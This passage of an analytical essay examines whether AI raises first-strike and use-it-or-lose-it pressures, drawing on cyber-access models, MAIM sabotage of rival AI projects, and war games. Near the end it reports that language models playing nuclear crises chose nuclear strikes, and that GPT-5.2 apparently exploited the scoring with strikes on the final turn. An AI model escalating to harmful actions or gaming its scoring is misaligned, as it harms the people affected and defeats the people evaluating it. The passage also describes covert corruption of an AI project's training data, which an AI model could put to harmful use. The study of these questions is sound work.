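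Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider a cyberattack on command links the most plausible way to prevent retaliation. Even a few hours' delay in the order to retaliate could give the attacker time to destroy the victim's remaining launchers and submarines. But the attacker could not test the intrusion on the real network without risking a war. Some states also have arrangements for retaliating if their leaders lose contact with their forces, such as the letters of instruction that Britain gives its submarine captains.

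Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude that AI cannot give leaders the near-certainty they would need to strike first. A strike that destroyed 95 per cent of 1,000 warheads would leave 50, enough to do enormous harm. The political scientist James Fearon takes a similar view, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). He thinks countermeasures could defeat these methods even if the attacker had AI far more capable than people.

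This reasoning is a stronger argument against attacking in peacetime than against preemption. A president who expects no attack compares 50 retaliatory warheads with none, and waits. A president who expects an attack compares 50 with 1,000. If 50 warheads would do nine-tenths as much harm as 1,000, striking first reduces the expected harm only when the probability of an attack is above 0.9. If leaders persuade themselves that 50 would do only half as much harm, that threshold falls to 0.5. But an opponent that is about to attack has probably dispersed its forces already, so the strike is less likely to destroy 95 per cent of them just when leaders are most tempted to launch it.

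### Machines that hide

Besmar could also use AI to plan its own concealment. RAND's *Military Deception* (2019), a commentary first published by War on the Rocks, predicted "fog of war machines", automated planners that make an enemy's information worse. They might slip fake signals into genuine radio traffic.

According to ScienceBlog's account of the 2026 RAND report, AI software could direct swarms of decoys, move troops when no satellite is overhead, and occasionally reveal a real unit to add to the confusion. The success of earlier deceptions, such as the phantom armies that helped conceal the plans for D-Day, often depended on a few talented amateurs, but software could run deceptions all the time.

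The RAND researchers also have a mathematical reason for thinking the hider can keep up. Combining reports from many sensors is an NP-hard problem, one for which nobody knows a method that is always both exact and fast. If three sensors each report the same ten lorries, there are about 13 trillion ways to match the reports. Decoys increase that number enormously.

The software may still work, since programs often find good approximate answers to NP-hard problems. An approximate answer may be enough for Arland to sink most of a fleet. It is much less useful to a nuclear attacker, who needs to be sure that the list includes every launcher.

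The war in Ukraine has not yet shown whether AI favours the side that strikes first or the side that strikes second. *The Future of Deception in War* (2025), a study of the war's lessons, finds that uncrewed systems and AI create both problems and opportunities for armies trying to deceive. Cheap drones and commercial satellites have made it much harder to hide. Armies can still use decoys, but they have to assume that someone is watching as soldiers unload them.

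### Fighting on without a link

Ukraine offers clearer evidence on jamming. In a September 2024 talk, *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, given after he visited Ukrainian drone makers and pilots, Scharre reported that both sides used drones heavily but flew most of them by remote control. Jamming could make those drones useless because they depended completely on the link to their pilots. The camera-guided Ukrainian interceptor that Kaluderovic described is one way to address this weakness.

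Suppose a pilot hits the target with 60 per cent of drones if the link holds, but jamming breaks the link four times in five. Under jamming, 12 out of 100 drones would hit. A simple guidance program that hits with 40 per cent of drones whether or not there is jamming would get 40 hits, more than three times as many, though it would do worse than the pilot without jamming. Arland's generals, who had planned to open the war with jamming, would have to expect 28 more hits from every 100 drones.

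These figures are invented. The advantage also has limits. Someone still has to send the drones to roughly the right place, so they are little help to a navy that has lost its radars. Once the link is gone, nobody can call them back if the target turns out to be a ferry. Arland could also buy the same drones and fly them through Besmar's jamming.

Being unable to recall or control a weapon is a much more serious objection when the weapon is nuclear. Horowitz notes that an uncrewed submarine or bomber could stay on patrol for months and might make a small nuclear force harder to destroy. Russia has described a nuclear-armed underwater drone called Poseidon, though experts disagree about whether it exists. The American general in charge of nuclear bombers said in 2016 that the new B-21 would have a crew and that he liked having "the man in the loop".

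A less controversial use of AI is in the communications network. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, suggested that automation could help launch orders get through after an attack had damaged the links. If engineers take 20 minutes to find a surviving route and software takes a second, Besmar recovers most of the first half-hour. The software cannot help if Arland has cut every route, so it is more useful in a network with 45 links than in one that depends on a single exchange.

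AI could also tempt commanders to concentrate control in one headquarters, because a general who can watch every unit on one screen may want to direct them all from it. Drones and precision strikes have made big headquarters very dangerous in Ukraine, which an American general called "the graveyard of command posts" in Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap*. The RAND researchers expect that armies will do best to keep *mission command*, in which senior officers set the goals and local units decide how to reach them, because headquarters and forward units each know things the other does not, however good the software.

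If Besmar's captains can act on the goals they received yesterday, Arland gains less by destroying the headquarters this morning. Nuclear forces cannot do this safely. Their equivalent is *pre-delegation*, which gives subordinates advance authority to use weapons if they lose contact with their leaders. It makes an attack on the leaders less useful, but it also lets more people start a nuclear war by mistake.

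### Who would trust the software?

Better warning could reduce the danger for both sides. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes a debate between optimists, who think AI could make nuclear early warning more accurate, and pessimists, who think automating nuclear systems is highly dangerous. Horowitz sees some truth in both positions. Software that recognised a launch sooner would leave leaders more time to check the alarm. But developers would have to train it on simulated attacks, because there are almost no real nuclear attacks to use.

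People might also trust AI too much. In 1983, the Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack, but the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction. But in experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues, which Horowitz cites, people who monitored a system with a very good but imperfect automated aid did worse than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid missed, and followed its advice even when other, fully reliable information contradicted it. The experiments predate current AI, but the problem they found was in how people used the aid.

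Horowitz expects trust in a new military technology to pass through three stages. At first people think it works better than it does. After some accidents they trust it less than it deserves, and with experience their expectations come to match its performance. He admits that some technologies improve steadily without early hype. The model is a rough guide to a process that could stall or reverse.

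Each stage would affect a crisis differently. An overconfident Arland might believe that its targeting software will find 19 of Besmar's 20 launchers when it will find only 12. It would then set F too low and attack on too little evidence. A distrustful Besmar might ignore software that had correctly identified an alarm as false, and attack as a result.

Horowitz argues that states' willingness to take such risks depends on how confident they already are in their second-strike capability. The United States has little reason to risk using unreliable software, because it believes its submarines would survive. In its 2022 nuclear review, it promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use. Russia, North Korea and Pakistan might be more tempted. Horowitz and colleagues made a similar argument in 2019, mostly about older systems that follow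 fixed rules.

If Horowitz is right, AI is most dangerous where the advantage of striking first is already large. A state that fears losing its missiles automates part of its response to save them. Its opponent must then allow for an attack caused by machine error as well as a deliberate one, so it considers an attack more likely. Two states with secure submarines could field the same software and have much less reason to worry.

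Horowitz presents this as a prediction. He says there is not yet enough evidence to decide between the optimists and the pessimists, because states have barely begun to put AI into their nuclear systems. The prediction also applies less directly to conventional war, where armed forces can adopt new software faster and a mistake is less likely to be fatal. Arland and Besmar, for example, might both use targeting software that neither would accept in a nuclear command post.

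### When belief is enough

Governments act on what they believe about each other's software. Suppose Arland's new targeting system does not work at all, so Besmar's true S is still 80 and its threshold ought to be 0.5. But Besmar's spies have passed on the manufacturer's claims, and its government thinks S is 160, which lowers its threshold to 0.25. Arland knows its system is useless, but if it learns what Besmar believes, it has good reason to expect an attack and may strike first.

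Rendall and colleagues argue similarly that fears of a disarming nuclear strike might make states quick to launch even if the fears were unjustified. In 2019, Horowitz and his colleagues thought automation was more likely to be seen as enabling attacks on nuclear forces than to actually enable them. Pimpale expects the belief to have effects long before anybody builds 100,000 interceptors. States that feared for their deterrent might build more warheads, allow less time for decisions and rely more on launching on warning. The last two changes would make a false alarm more dangerous.

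A government would find such a belief hard to correct. Inspectors can count missiles and aircraft, but Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI this way, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise. Winter-Levy notes that rivals might not even notice if the United States began using AI to process its intelligence. Arland could invite Besmar's engineers to examine the useless system, but they might suspect that Arland was hiding a working one elsewhere.

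Winter-Levy warns of dangerous windows in which AI improves faster than threatened states can adapt their forces. If Besmar needs three years to build tunnels and decoys, and Arland's software becomes good enough to threaten Besmar's forces after one, Besmar is vulnerable for two years. Its government may overestimate the danger in that period, and Arland's may feel it has to act before the tunnels are finished.

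False beliefs can also discourage an attack. If Arland's software counts 100 launchers when Besmar has only 20, Arland's president has a reason to wait, even if all 20 are parked in the open.

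## Why would a state use an AI capability for fear of losing it?

Suppose Besmar buys AI software that lets its ten ships share targets and fight as one fleet. The software runs in a single data centre on the coast, and the captains stop practising without it. Besmar's fleet has a strength of 100 while the data centre works and 20 if it fails, and Arland's fleet has a strength of 50. Arland would lose an ordinary battle but win if it first destroyed the data centre with missiles, so it has a reason to strike first. Besmar knows this, which gives it a reason to destroy the missiles before Arland can fire them.

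Jacquelyn Schneider set out this *capability/vulnerability paradox* in CNAS's *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (2016), a report for a Washington think tank.

### Stronger, and easier to cripple

Schneider's example is the radar that guides the SA-3, an old anti-aircraft missile. With the original analogue radar, which needs a skilled crew, the missile has an advertised 50 per cent chance of destroying its target. The digital upgrade is easier to read, can receive targets from other sensors, and raises the advertised chance to between 72 and 99 per cent. But an enemy can attack its software and network connections, and a crew trained only on the digital version may not notice a false picture or know how to override it. At 72 per cent, the upgraded missile would destroy fewer targets on average than the old one if an enemy could shut it down more than about three times in ten.

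A state's ability to fight without its network matters more than how advanced the network is. CNAS distinguishes digitally enabled forces, which can fall back on older methods, from digitally dependent ones, which cannot. In 2016 few states, if any, were completely dependent, but the United States, Britain and increasingly China were moving that way. American aircraft, for example, sent their intelligence to a dozen processing centres. If they lost the link, they would have to land and upload it by hand.

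If Besmar's captains kept practising without the software, its fleet might score 80 with the data centre and 60 without it. Either score would beat Arland's 50, so neither side would gain much by rushing, though Besmar's peak strength would be 20 points lower. Schneider thought a middle position like this would be the most stable. In The National Interest's *America's Digital Dependency and the Capability/Vulnerability Paradox*, she pointed out that the floppy disks government auditors had criticised in the American nuclear command system also made the system harder to hack.

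In 2019 Schneider extended the argument to military revolutions. She argued that a new capability is most dangerous when its owner depends on it heavily and opponents can exploit its weaknesses, and she expected centralisation and reliance on data to make digital forces more dependent and easier to exploit. AI increases both, since it works best on large amounts of data gathered in one place. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, she mentions possible remedies, such as keeping a working digital copy of the system or spreading the work over several kinds of cloud, but they cost money and make the network more complicated.

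Her historical precedent is Japan's navy, which engines made powerful but dependent on imported oil. The American embargo threatened to immobilize it, and that threat weighed heavily in the decision to attack Pearl Harbor. The precedent fits the paradox only partly, because Japan was running out of fuel whether or not anybody attacked it. Its motive was closer to prevention than to fear of an imminent strike.

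The paradox probably tempts the weaker side more than the stronger one. Arland knows where the data centre is, but Besmar can protect it by striking first only if it can find and destroy whatever Arland would use to attack it. Besmar may be able to do that to missile launchers, but Arland's hackers could work from almost any building. Schneider also relied on a consensus she saw in 2016 that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace. Reviewing that debate in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University found that scholars leaned towards that view but did not all agree, and that AI would help attackers and defenders in different ways.

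### Four conditions

A state feels strong pressure to use an AI capability before losing it only if four things are true:

1. The capability matters to the outcome of the war.
2. The opponent can destroy or disable it soon.
3. The owner cannot replace it in time.
4. Using it early gains more than the resulting war costs.

AI assets differ most on the third condition.

| Asset | How the owner could lose it | Replacement during a crisis | A cheaper step than attacking |
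|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Tampering, or destruction of every copy | Quick, if a clean copy survives | Store more copies |
| Computing centre | Strikes on the building, power or cooling | Repairs can take months | Move urgent work elsewhere |
| Data link | Jamming or cut cables | Quick only if other routes exist | Issue orders that work without the link |
| Drones based near the front | Strikes on their base | Slow | Scatter them |
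| Secret access to an enemy network | Discovery, or a routine update | Days to months | Prepare a second way in |

A model's weights are a file that can be copied, so Arland would have to destroy every copy to deprive Besmar of the model. If Besmar keeps five copies and Arland has an 80 per cent chance of destroying each, Arland has about a one in three chance of destroying all five. With ten copies, the chance falls to about one in nine. But each copy could also be stolen. Lohn warns that a model that has absorbed many classified reports would be far easier to steal than the reports themselves, which are stored in separate places. Besmar would still have its model after a theft, but it might lose its lead.

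A model's weights are no use without chips to run them, and a large computing centre cannot be copied quickly. Fear of losing the centre is therefore a plausible reason for haste, but only if the coming battle depends on it. Besmar's coastal data centre meets this condition because the fleet fights badly without it. A centre training next year's model does not, because it would hardly affect a battle over the strait this week.

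Drones on a forward island are more like the exposed bombers of the 1950s. They may be very useful in the first hour but destroyed in the second. Data links are different again because nobody can store a link for later, so Besmar can only fight while it has one or learn to fight without it.

### A way in that may not last

Secret access to an enemy's network is the most perishable of these assets. Suppose Arland's hackers have a way into Besmar's fleet headquarters, and it has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each day. Besmar's engineers might find it, or close it by accident when they update their software. Its chance of surviving a week is 0.9 to the power of seven, or about 48 per cent.

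Now suppose Arland loses 40 if it strikes first. If Besmar attacks at the end of the week, Arland loses 80 if it still has the access and 120 if it does not. With a 48 per cent chance of keeping the access, Arland's expected loss from being struck first is about 101. It will therefore attack if it is more than 40 per cent sure that Besmar will. If the access were certain to last, that threshold (F/S) would be 50 per cent.

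If the hackers can rebuild the access within a day whenever they lose it, they will have it on the seventh day about 91 per cent of the time, and Arland's threshold rises to 48 per cent. This removes most of the pressure, even though Besmar's engineers close the access as often as before.

AI could speed up both the closing and the rebuilding. The lower half of the table shows the case where Besmar's engineers use AI to find intruders three times as often.

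| Daily chance that the access survives | Time to rebuild it | Chance that Arland has it after a week | Arland's threshold for attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Too long to matter | 48% | 40% |
| 90% | One day | 91% | 48% |
| 70% | Too long to matter | 8% | 34% |
| 70% | One day | 77% | 45% |

Lohn argues that AI could either reduce or increase the pressure to act early. If AI lets attackers gain access when they need it, they have less reason to use what they already have, and less reason during a crisis to plant code that the other side might discover and misread. But if AI mainly helps defenders find flaws, or helps rival hackers use up the same flaws first, attackers will feel more pressure to act early. In the table, rebuilding within a day more than offsets the better defence, but that result depends on the rebuilding time, which is invented.

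Some parts of an intrusion may be hard to speed up. For example, Lohn says the online accounts and identities that attackers use to hide who they are may take time to look genuine. Companies that rent out servers could slow attackers further by checking their customers. Lohn calls his assessments preliminary and offers arguments rather than measurements of how long access lasts.

Faster access lets Arland wait, but it also gives Besmar more to fear from waiting, which the table does not show. If Arland can break back in within a day, Besmar gains little by throwing the hackers out. Besmar may also get less warning, because Arland no longer has to spend months preparing inside Besmar's network.

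This would matter little if Arland could use its access without starting a war. States hack each other constantly, and Lohn notes that many people regard cyberattacks as a low-stakes alternative to force. But blinding a headquarters for an hour achieves little by itself, because Besmar would recover, fix the vulnerability and put its forces on alert.

*Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) applies use-it-or-lose-it reasoning to CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme from the Cold War. An East German intelligence officer obtained documents about it, supposedly from a NATO source. They described blocking Soviet communications immediately before an attack and using computer-simulated voices to give false orders to aircraft and submarines. Gartzke and Lindsay reason that the United States could have used such methods only once, and only together with a massive strike on Soviet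 nuclear forces, so planners would have felt they had to use the whole plan or lose it. The details remain sketchy, so this is better evidence of how planners might think than of what the United States intended to do.

### A weapon that cannot be shown

A government can often get what it wants by displaying a powerful weapon. Soviet leaders drove missiles through Red Square, and knowing about the missiles did not help anyone stop them. Access to a network is different, because a defender who learns of it can close it. Gartzke and Lindsay note that Stuxnet, the code that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but defenders patched against it within weeks of its discovery. A software flaw that the software's maker does not know about may sell for hundreds of thousands of dollars and be worth almost nothing once it is public.

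They call the result the *cyber commitment problem*. Arland could bargain with its access only if Besmar could credibly promise not to close it, and Besmar cannot. A vague threat is no better, because a country with no access could make the same threat.

Suppose Arland and Besmar each think they have an even chance of winning a war over the strait, until Arland's access raises its chance to 0.8. War costs each side a tenth of the strait's value. Arland now expects fighting to yield 0.7 of that value and will not accept less in a settlement. Besmar still thinks its chance is 0.5, so it holds out for at least 0.4. Their demands add up to 1.1 times the strait's value, so no settlement can satisfy both. If Besmar knew about the access and couldn't counter it, it would settle for as little as 0.1, and they could avoid a war. But Besmar could counter the access if it knew, so Arland keeps it secret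 and the talks fail.

In this example Arland fights because its access is very useful in a war but of little use in a negotiation. Fear of losing the access makes this worse by giving the talks a deadline that only Arland knows about, and even its own diplomats may not know. Lindsay, in *Digital Strangelove*, says that the secrecy around such operations makes it harder for the people involved to coordinate, though he accepts that a state might reasonably want the operations ready in case deterrence fails.

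Gartzke and Lindsay are mainly concerned with nuclear weapons. If an intruder has secretly compromised a nuclear state's command links, that state may go on making threats it can no longer carry out. Its opponent knows this and does not back down. They consider the hidden weakness more dangerous than a visible attack, which might frighten the victim into using its weapons but might also persuade it to compromise.

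The commitment problem arises when defenders can easily close off an attacker's access. Gartzke and Lindsay allow for exceptions, such as implants in hardware that engineers cannot reach quickly. Another exception would be an attacker that can quickly rebuild its access. If Arland could get back in within a day, it could reveal one way in, let Besmar close it, and then open a second to show that it can regain access. Lohn similarly suggests that attackers with a large enough advantage would no longer need surprise. He doubts that AI will clearly give them that advantage, and until it does, attackers have good reason to stay silent.

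### Move it, copy it or hide it

One objection is that no state should start a war to save something that is useful only in a war. Suppose Arland keeps 200 drones on an island near Besmar, and Besmar has a 50 per cent chance of destroying them at the start of a war. Losing them would add 30 to Arland's losses. As before, Arland loses 40 if it strikes first and 80 if Besmar strikes first but the drones survive. Arland thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Besmar will attack.

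- If Arland attacks now, it loses 40.
- If it waits and leaves the drones where they are, it expects to lose 19.
- If it spends 1 point on scattering the drones, which cuts the chance of losing them to 10 per cent, it expects to lose 17.6.

The danger to the drones accounts for only 3 of the 19 points, a very poor reason for war. Kroenig and Massa's objection that "use it or lose it" is a false dilemma applies well here. Many AI assets are even easier to protect than drones. Engineers can copy a model to another site in far less time than it takes to fight a war, and hackers can leave their code dormant.

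The objection is weaker when Arland already thinks war is likely. If it leaves the drones on the island, it will strike once it puts the chance of being attacked above 42 per cent. If it scatters them, that threshold rises to 47 per cent. At 45 per cent, Arland would strike if the drones were on the island and wait if they were scattered. Fear of losing the drones changes its decision only within this narrow range. The range would be wider for an asset that mattered much more to the war, as Besmar's data centre does.

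For nuclear weapons, the threat of retaliation makes the fourth condition very hard to meet. But a small nuclear state may believe that it will not survive a conventional war either. Schneider's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* describes the argument that doubts about its command links would be enough to make North Korea use nuclear weapons preemptively. In that case, the opponent has the AI or cyber capability that threatens those links, and North Korea fears losing its nuclear weapons.

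Software might also leave a government no time to choose a less drastic step. CNAS warned in 2016 that network defences that automatically hack back could act as tripwires. If Besmar's defences disabled Arland's servers within seconds of finding an intruder, Arland's government might have to decide whether it was at war before it had considered moving anything.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a war game with 580 players to examine how real leaders would weigh such choices.

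### Sabotaging a rival's programme before it matures

A state may also fear losing its position over several years because its rival is building an AI system that could leave it permanently weaker. Destroying that system early, when the state expects no imminent attack, would be a preventive strike.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would let a rival build AI that far exceeds human abilities, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other states would therefore sabotage the project, and because every government could foresee this, none would race ahead. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

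*Superintelligence Strategy* describes increasingly serious steps a state could take against a rival's AI project. Spies would first find out what the rival was building. Insiders or hackers could then secretly corrupt the training data or make the chips fail more often. Training runs go wrong for many ordinary reasons, so the victim might not suspect sabotage. If covert sabotage failed, the attacker could openly disable the data centre's cooling or power supply, and then fire missiles at it.

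Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think such projects would be very hard to protect. No defence can currently stop hypersonic missiles from hitting an above-ground data centre. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and saboteurs could strike during construction. Iranian drone strikes in the Gulf showed that large data centres are easy to damage. But Iran was already at war and was not trying to stop an AI programme, so the strikes are not evidence that a state would attack such a programme in peacetime.

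A preventive attack becomes tempting if waiting would make it harder. Suppose Besmar thinks Arland's project has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding, and that Besmar would lose 100 if it did. Besmar could sabotage the project, but would lose 20 to retaliation. The sabotage would have an 80 per cent chance of working this year, but only a 40 per cent chance next year, once Arland has moved the project underground. Besmar expects to lose 30 if it does nothing, 26 if it attacks this year and 38 if it attacks next year, so it seems to have to attack this year or not at all.

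But suppose that by next year Besmar's spies will know whether the project is going to succeed. Besmar can then wait and attack only if the project is going to succeed, which lowers its expected loss to 24. Waiting becomes the best choice, even though sabotage will be half as likely to work next year. The temptation to attack early therefore depends on how much a state expects to learn by waiting.

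One weak point in MAIM is that a would-be saboteur must tell a dangerous AI project from an ordinary commercial one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject a voluntary pause in AI development because of much the same problem, since nobody could verify it. They propose inspections, perhaps by AI systems that could check a site without revealing its secrets, but describe these as speculative. A state that guessed wrong might attack a harmless data centre or miss the dangerous one.

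The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also loose. A nuclear state threatens to retaliate, so it can wait until it has been attacked. Under MAIM, a state has to attack first, based on a forecast of what its rival's software will be able to do. A nuclear-armed rival can threaten to retaliate for a missile strike on its data centres. Sabotage may only delay the project, because the engineers keep their knowledge and perhaps a copy of the weights. A state with enough access to corrupt the weights might do better to steal them and catch up.

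Winter-Levy and Lalwani's doubts about disarming strikes also weaken the motive. If a nuclear state could still retaliate against a rival with far better AI, falling behind would harm it but would not threaten its survival in the way MAIM assumes. That argument does not apply to a country without nuclear weapons, and it does not address the fear that the rival might lose control of its AI.

MAIM has a commitment problem too. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write that each side's readiness to sabotage must be "common knowledge" to deter the other. But the covert methods states would prefer depend on secret access, and a rival that learned how its enemies had got in would lock them out. A state can reveal that it has missiles aimed at a data centre without making them useless, so the threat would probably have to rest on missiles, the method most likely to start a war.

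## What happens in war games and experiments?

In an invented crisis, researchers can give some players a weakness that others lack and compare what they do. The players have included students, military officers and officials, and more recently language models. A real crisis doesn't allow this comparison. If Besmar attacks after losing its radars, nobody can rerun the night with the radars working to see whether it would have waited.

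If the argument so far is right, a side should be quicker to attack when it fears being disarmed or has found a way to disarm its opponent, and it should make worse decisions when it has lost its sensors. Four recent studies bear on these predictions, though none was designed to test all of them.

### A weakness and a way in

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* reports the largest of the games with human players. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran it over two years with 580 players in 115 teams. They held sessions at the US Naval War College, several universities, a nuclear weapons laboratory, and a meeting of Indian and Pakistani experts in Thailand.

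Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of Our State, a nuclear power evenly matched with its neighbour, Other State. In the first crisis, Other State stirs up an uprising in a border region of Our State, declares the region its own and threatens to defend it with nuclear weapons. In the second, Other State invades, readies its nuclear forces and considers using them first. Teams had about three hours to discuss both crises, choose from 16 kinds of action and write their plans. No opposing team responded, and a team's actions in the first crisis did not affect the second.

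The researchers randomly assigned each team to have a way into Other State's NC3, a weakness in its own NC3, both or neither. They told teams with the way in that their hackers' access would probably work and would stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. They told teams with the weakness that Other State had this kind of access to their NC3, and that it was unclear how to fix the problem.

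None of the teams with only the weakness used nuclear weapons, though they should have been among the quickest to do so if fear of going second leads states to attack.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first crisis | Nuclear use, second crisis | Cyberattack on enemy NC3, second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 28% | None | Just over 30% of all teams without a way in planned one anyway |
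| Weakness only | 28% | None | As above |
| Way in only | 41% | 21% | 82% |
| Both | 38% | 11% | 92% |

If the four groups were about the same size, roughly six teams with only the way in used nuclear weapons, and three with both did. If the way in made no difference, the chance that all nine would be in the half of the teams that had it is about one in 500, the same as tossing nine heads in a row, so the way in probably did have an effect. The gap between six and three is much weaker evidence, because nine tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly about half the time. The difference in alerts during the first crisis is about seven teams and could also be luck.

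The players' explanations help to show why the weakness did not lead to attacks. Among those whose team had only the weakness, 60 per cent in the first crisis and 48 per cent in the second said it made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. One wrote that "we didn't think we'd be able to" use them. Use-or-lose pressure requires a weapon that still works but may stop working later, and these players suspected that theirs had already stopped. A team that expected its launch system to work for six more hours and then fail might have behaved differently.

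The threshold F/S also suggests why a way to stop Besmar launching mattered more than a weakness in Arland's own NC3. When both sides had secure nuclear forces, Arland's loss was 98 if it struck first (F) and 99 if it was struck first (S). A weakness in Arland's NC3 could raise S only to 100, because Arland already faced ruin, so the threshold would fall only from 0.99 to 0.98. But a way to stop Besmar launching might cut F to 40, which would lower the threshold to about 0.4. In a conventional crisis, S has much more room to rise, so a weakness could matter more. The game did not test this because it did not include a conventional crisis.

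### From a cyberattack to an air strike

Cyber access to the enemy's NC3 also changed what teams did with their other forces. In the second crisis, 43 teams planned to attack Other State's ability to use nuclear weapons. Of these, 20 relied on the cyberattack, 19 combined it with other attacks, and only four planned other attacks without it. One team planned to shut down the enemy's NC3, destroy its nuclear weapons with conventional strikes and then retake the lost territory. Gartzke and Lindsay had expected this kind of combination.

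An attack on the system that launches nuclear weapons is among the most alarming a nuclear power could discover, but many players thought the cyberattack was less likely than an air strike to cause escalation because it was covert. In the first crisis, a weakness in their own system made some teams more cautious. Teams with both this weakness and a way into their rival's system were about half as likely to use the way in as teams with only the way in, but this caution had gone by the second crisis.

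The researchers attributed much of this to overconfidence. The cards described the way in and the weakness in nearly identical words, but players tended to trust the first and play down the second. Many teams planned to repair the weakness, though their instructions gave them no way to do so.

Calling the players overconfident is only partly fair, because the researchers had told them that the attack would probably work. The teams that planned such an attack without access to the target are better evidence of overconfidence. They had no information about what their hackers could do, yet some still made the attack the centre of their plan. The researchers also deliberately chose an unusually powerful attack, and say that one like it would be unlikely except against a very centralised system with few back-ups.

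Some teams responded to the weakness by giving junior commanders authority to launch or by planning to automate the launch. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3, and planned to inform Other State. Under that order, a cyberattack that killed nobody could have started a nuclear war. The evidence is mainly quotations from teams' plans, so it is better evidence that players considered such measures than of how much more common the weakness made them.

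The game tested the fear of losing control over nuclear weapons and the temptation to take that control away from an enemy, but not what happens when a government loses information. Every team read the same complete briefing, and none lost access to information during the game.

### Telling a model that hesitation is fatal

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London used language models instead of people to play the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games. The two models in a game moved simultaneously. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

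The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. They saw only descriptions of the actions, but Payne also gave each one a value. A full-scale conventional assault counts as 80, a first nuclear strike on a military target as 450 and all-out nuclear war as 1,000.

One of the seven scenarios is about fear of going second. Each model is told that its opponent may launch a massive nuclear attack within hours, and that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate." Gemini started an all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn of one such game, the only time in the tournament that a model deliberately chose that action. Claude began its game against Gemini in the same scenario by ordering its forces back to their pre-crisis positions. It reasoned that its intelligence was incomplete and that acting on a mistake could cause the war it wanted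 to prevent. Claude later escalated and won.

These games provide little evidence about whether a first-strike advantage causes attacks. Each model reads in its prompt that the advantage exists, that an attack is probably coming and that failing to act first means certain destruction. If it believes all this, the threshold rule leads almost automatically to a strike. The scenario therefore measures how readily a model accepts alarming intelligence. To measure the effect of the advantage itself, Payne would have to run the same crisis with and without the sentence that describes it.

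The tournament's other evidence on going first is also weak. The state designated as the aggressor won 10 of the 18 games between different models, close to what chance would produce. Both sides moved simultaneously on every turn, so the aggressor could not strike before its opponent could act.

### Twelve turns left

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline in the story and could run for 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won by then, the side holding more territory won.

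| Model | Games won, no deadline | Games won, deadline | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

The wins exclude games that a model played against itself. On average, the deadline hardly changed how far Claude and Gemini escalated, but it had a large effect on GPT-5.2. That model used nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline (counting both sides of the game it played against itself) and in all eight of its appearances with a deadline.

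In one game, the two sides competed for mineral rights that would all go to whichever side held more territory after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that "there is no future turn to recover", ordered a limited nuclear strike and won. Its opponents had often learned to expect restraint from it, and some ignored signs that its behavior was about to change.

Two of GPT-5.2's deadline games reached all-out nuclear war, though GPT-5.2 did not choose all-out war in either. Payne programmed the game to replace some nuclear-level actions with more severe ones, to represent accidents and unauthorised acts. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one game and several nuclear strikes on military targets in the other, and the game replaced both with attacks on cities.

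The change in GPT-5.2 is too large to dismiss as luck, but the deadline may not be the only cause. Payne acknowledges that he built the deadlines into particular scenarios instead of adding them separately. The scenarios with deadlines included an imminent nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government, while those without were about allies' confidence and a rising rival power. A model might escalate more in the deadline scenarios because they are more frightening.

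The scoring is another possible explanation. The side that takes the harsher action on a turn generally gains territory, and the gain grows with the gap between the two sides' actions. If the game ends on that turn, the opponent cannot respond, so a nuclear strike on the last turn can win the game without the retaliation a real government would face. GPT-5.2 may have been responding sensibly to the rules it could infer. Half of the deadline games ended on the deadline or within two turns of it.

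The rules may also help explain why no model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when it was losing. Opponents backed down after only 4 of the 28 turns in which a model used nuclear weapons.

A deadline is different from a first-strike advantage, but it resembles the pressure on Arland's hackers when they expect to lose their access within a week. Payne's games make it reasonable to worry that if a president asked an AI adviser what to do before the hackers lost access, the way the question described the time limit might change the answer. The games do not show how a president would react to the advice, because no person took part in the decisions.

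### What players did not know

*Algorithmic Stability*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes two games that the think tank ran in 2023 with 29 players. Each player had at least ten years' experience in national security. Players advised Green State, whose small ally had a maritime dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. The researchers had scripted Purple State to escalate in every round.

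The players were randomly assigned to two groups. One group received an estimate of how Purple's AI compared with Green's. The other knew that Purple used AI but not how capable it was or how far Purple's leaders relied on it. The briefings were otherwise identical.

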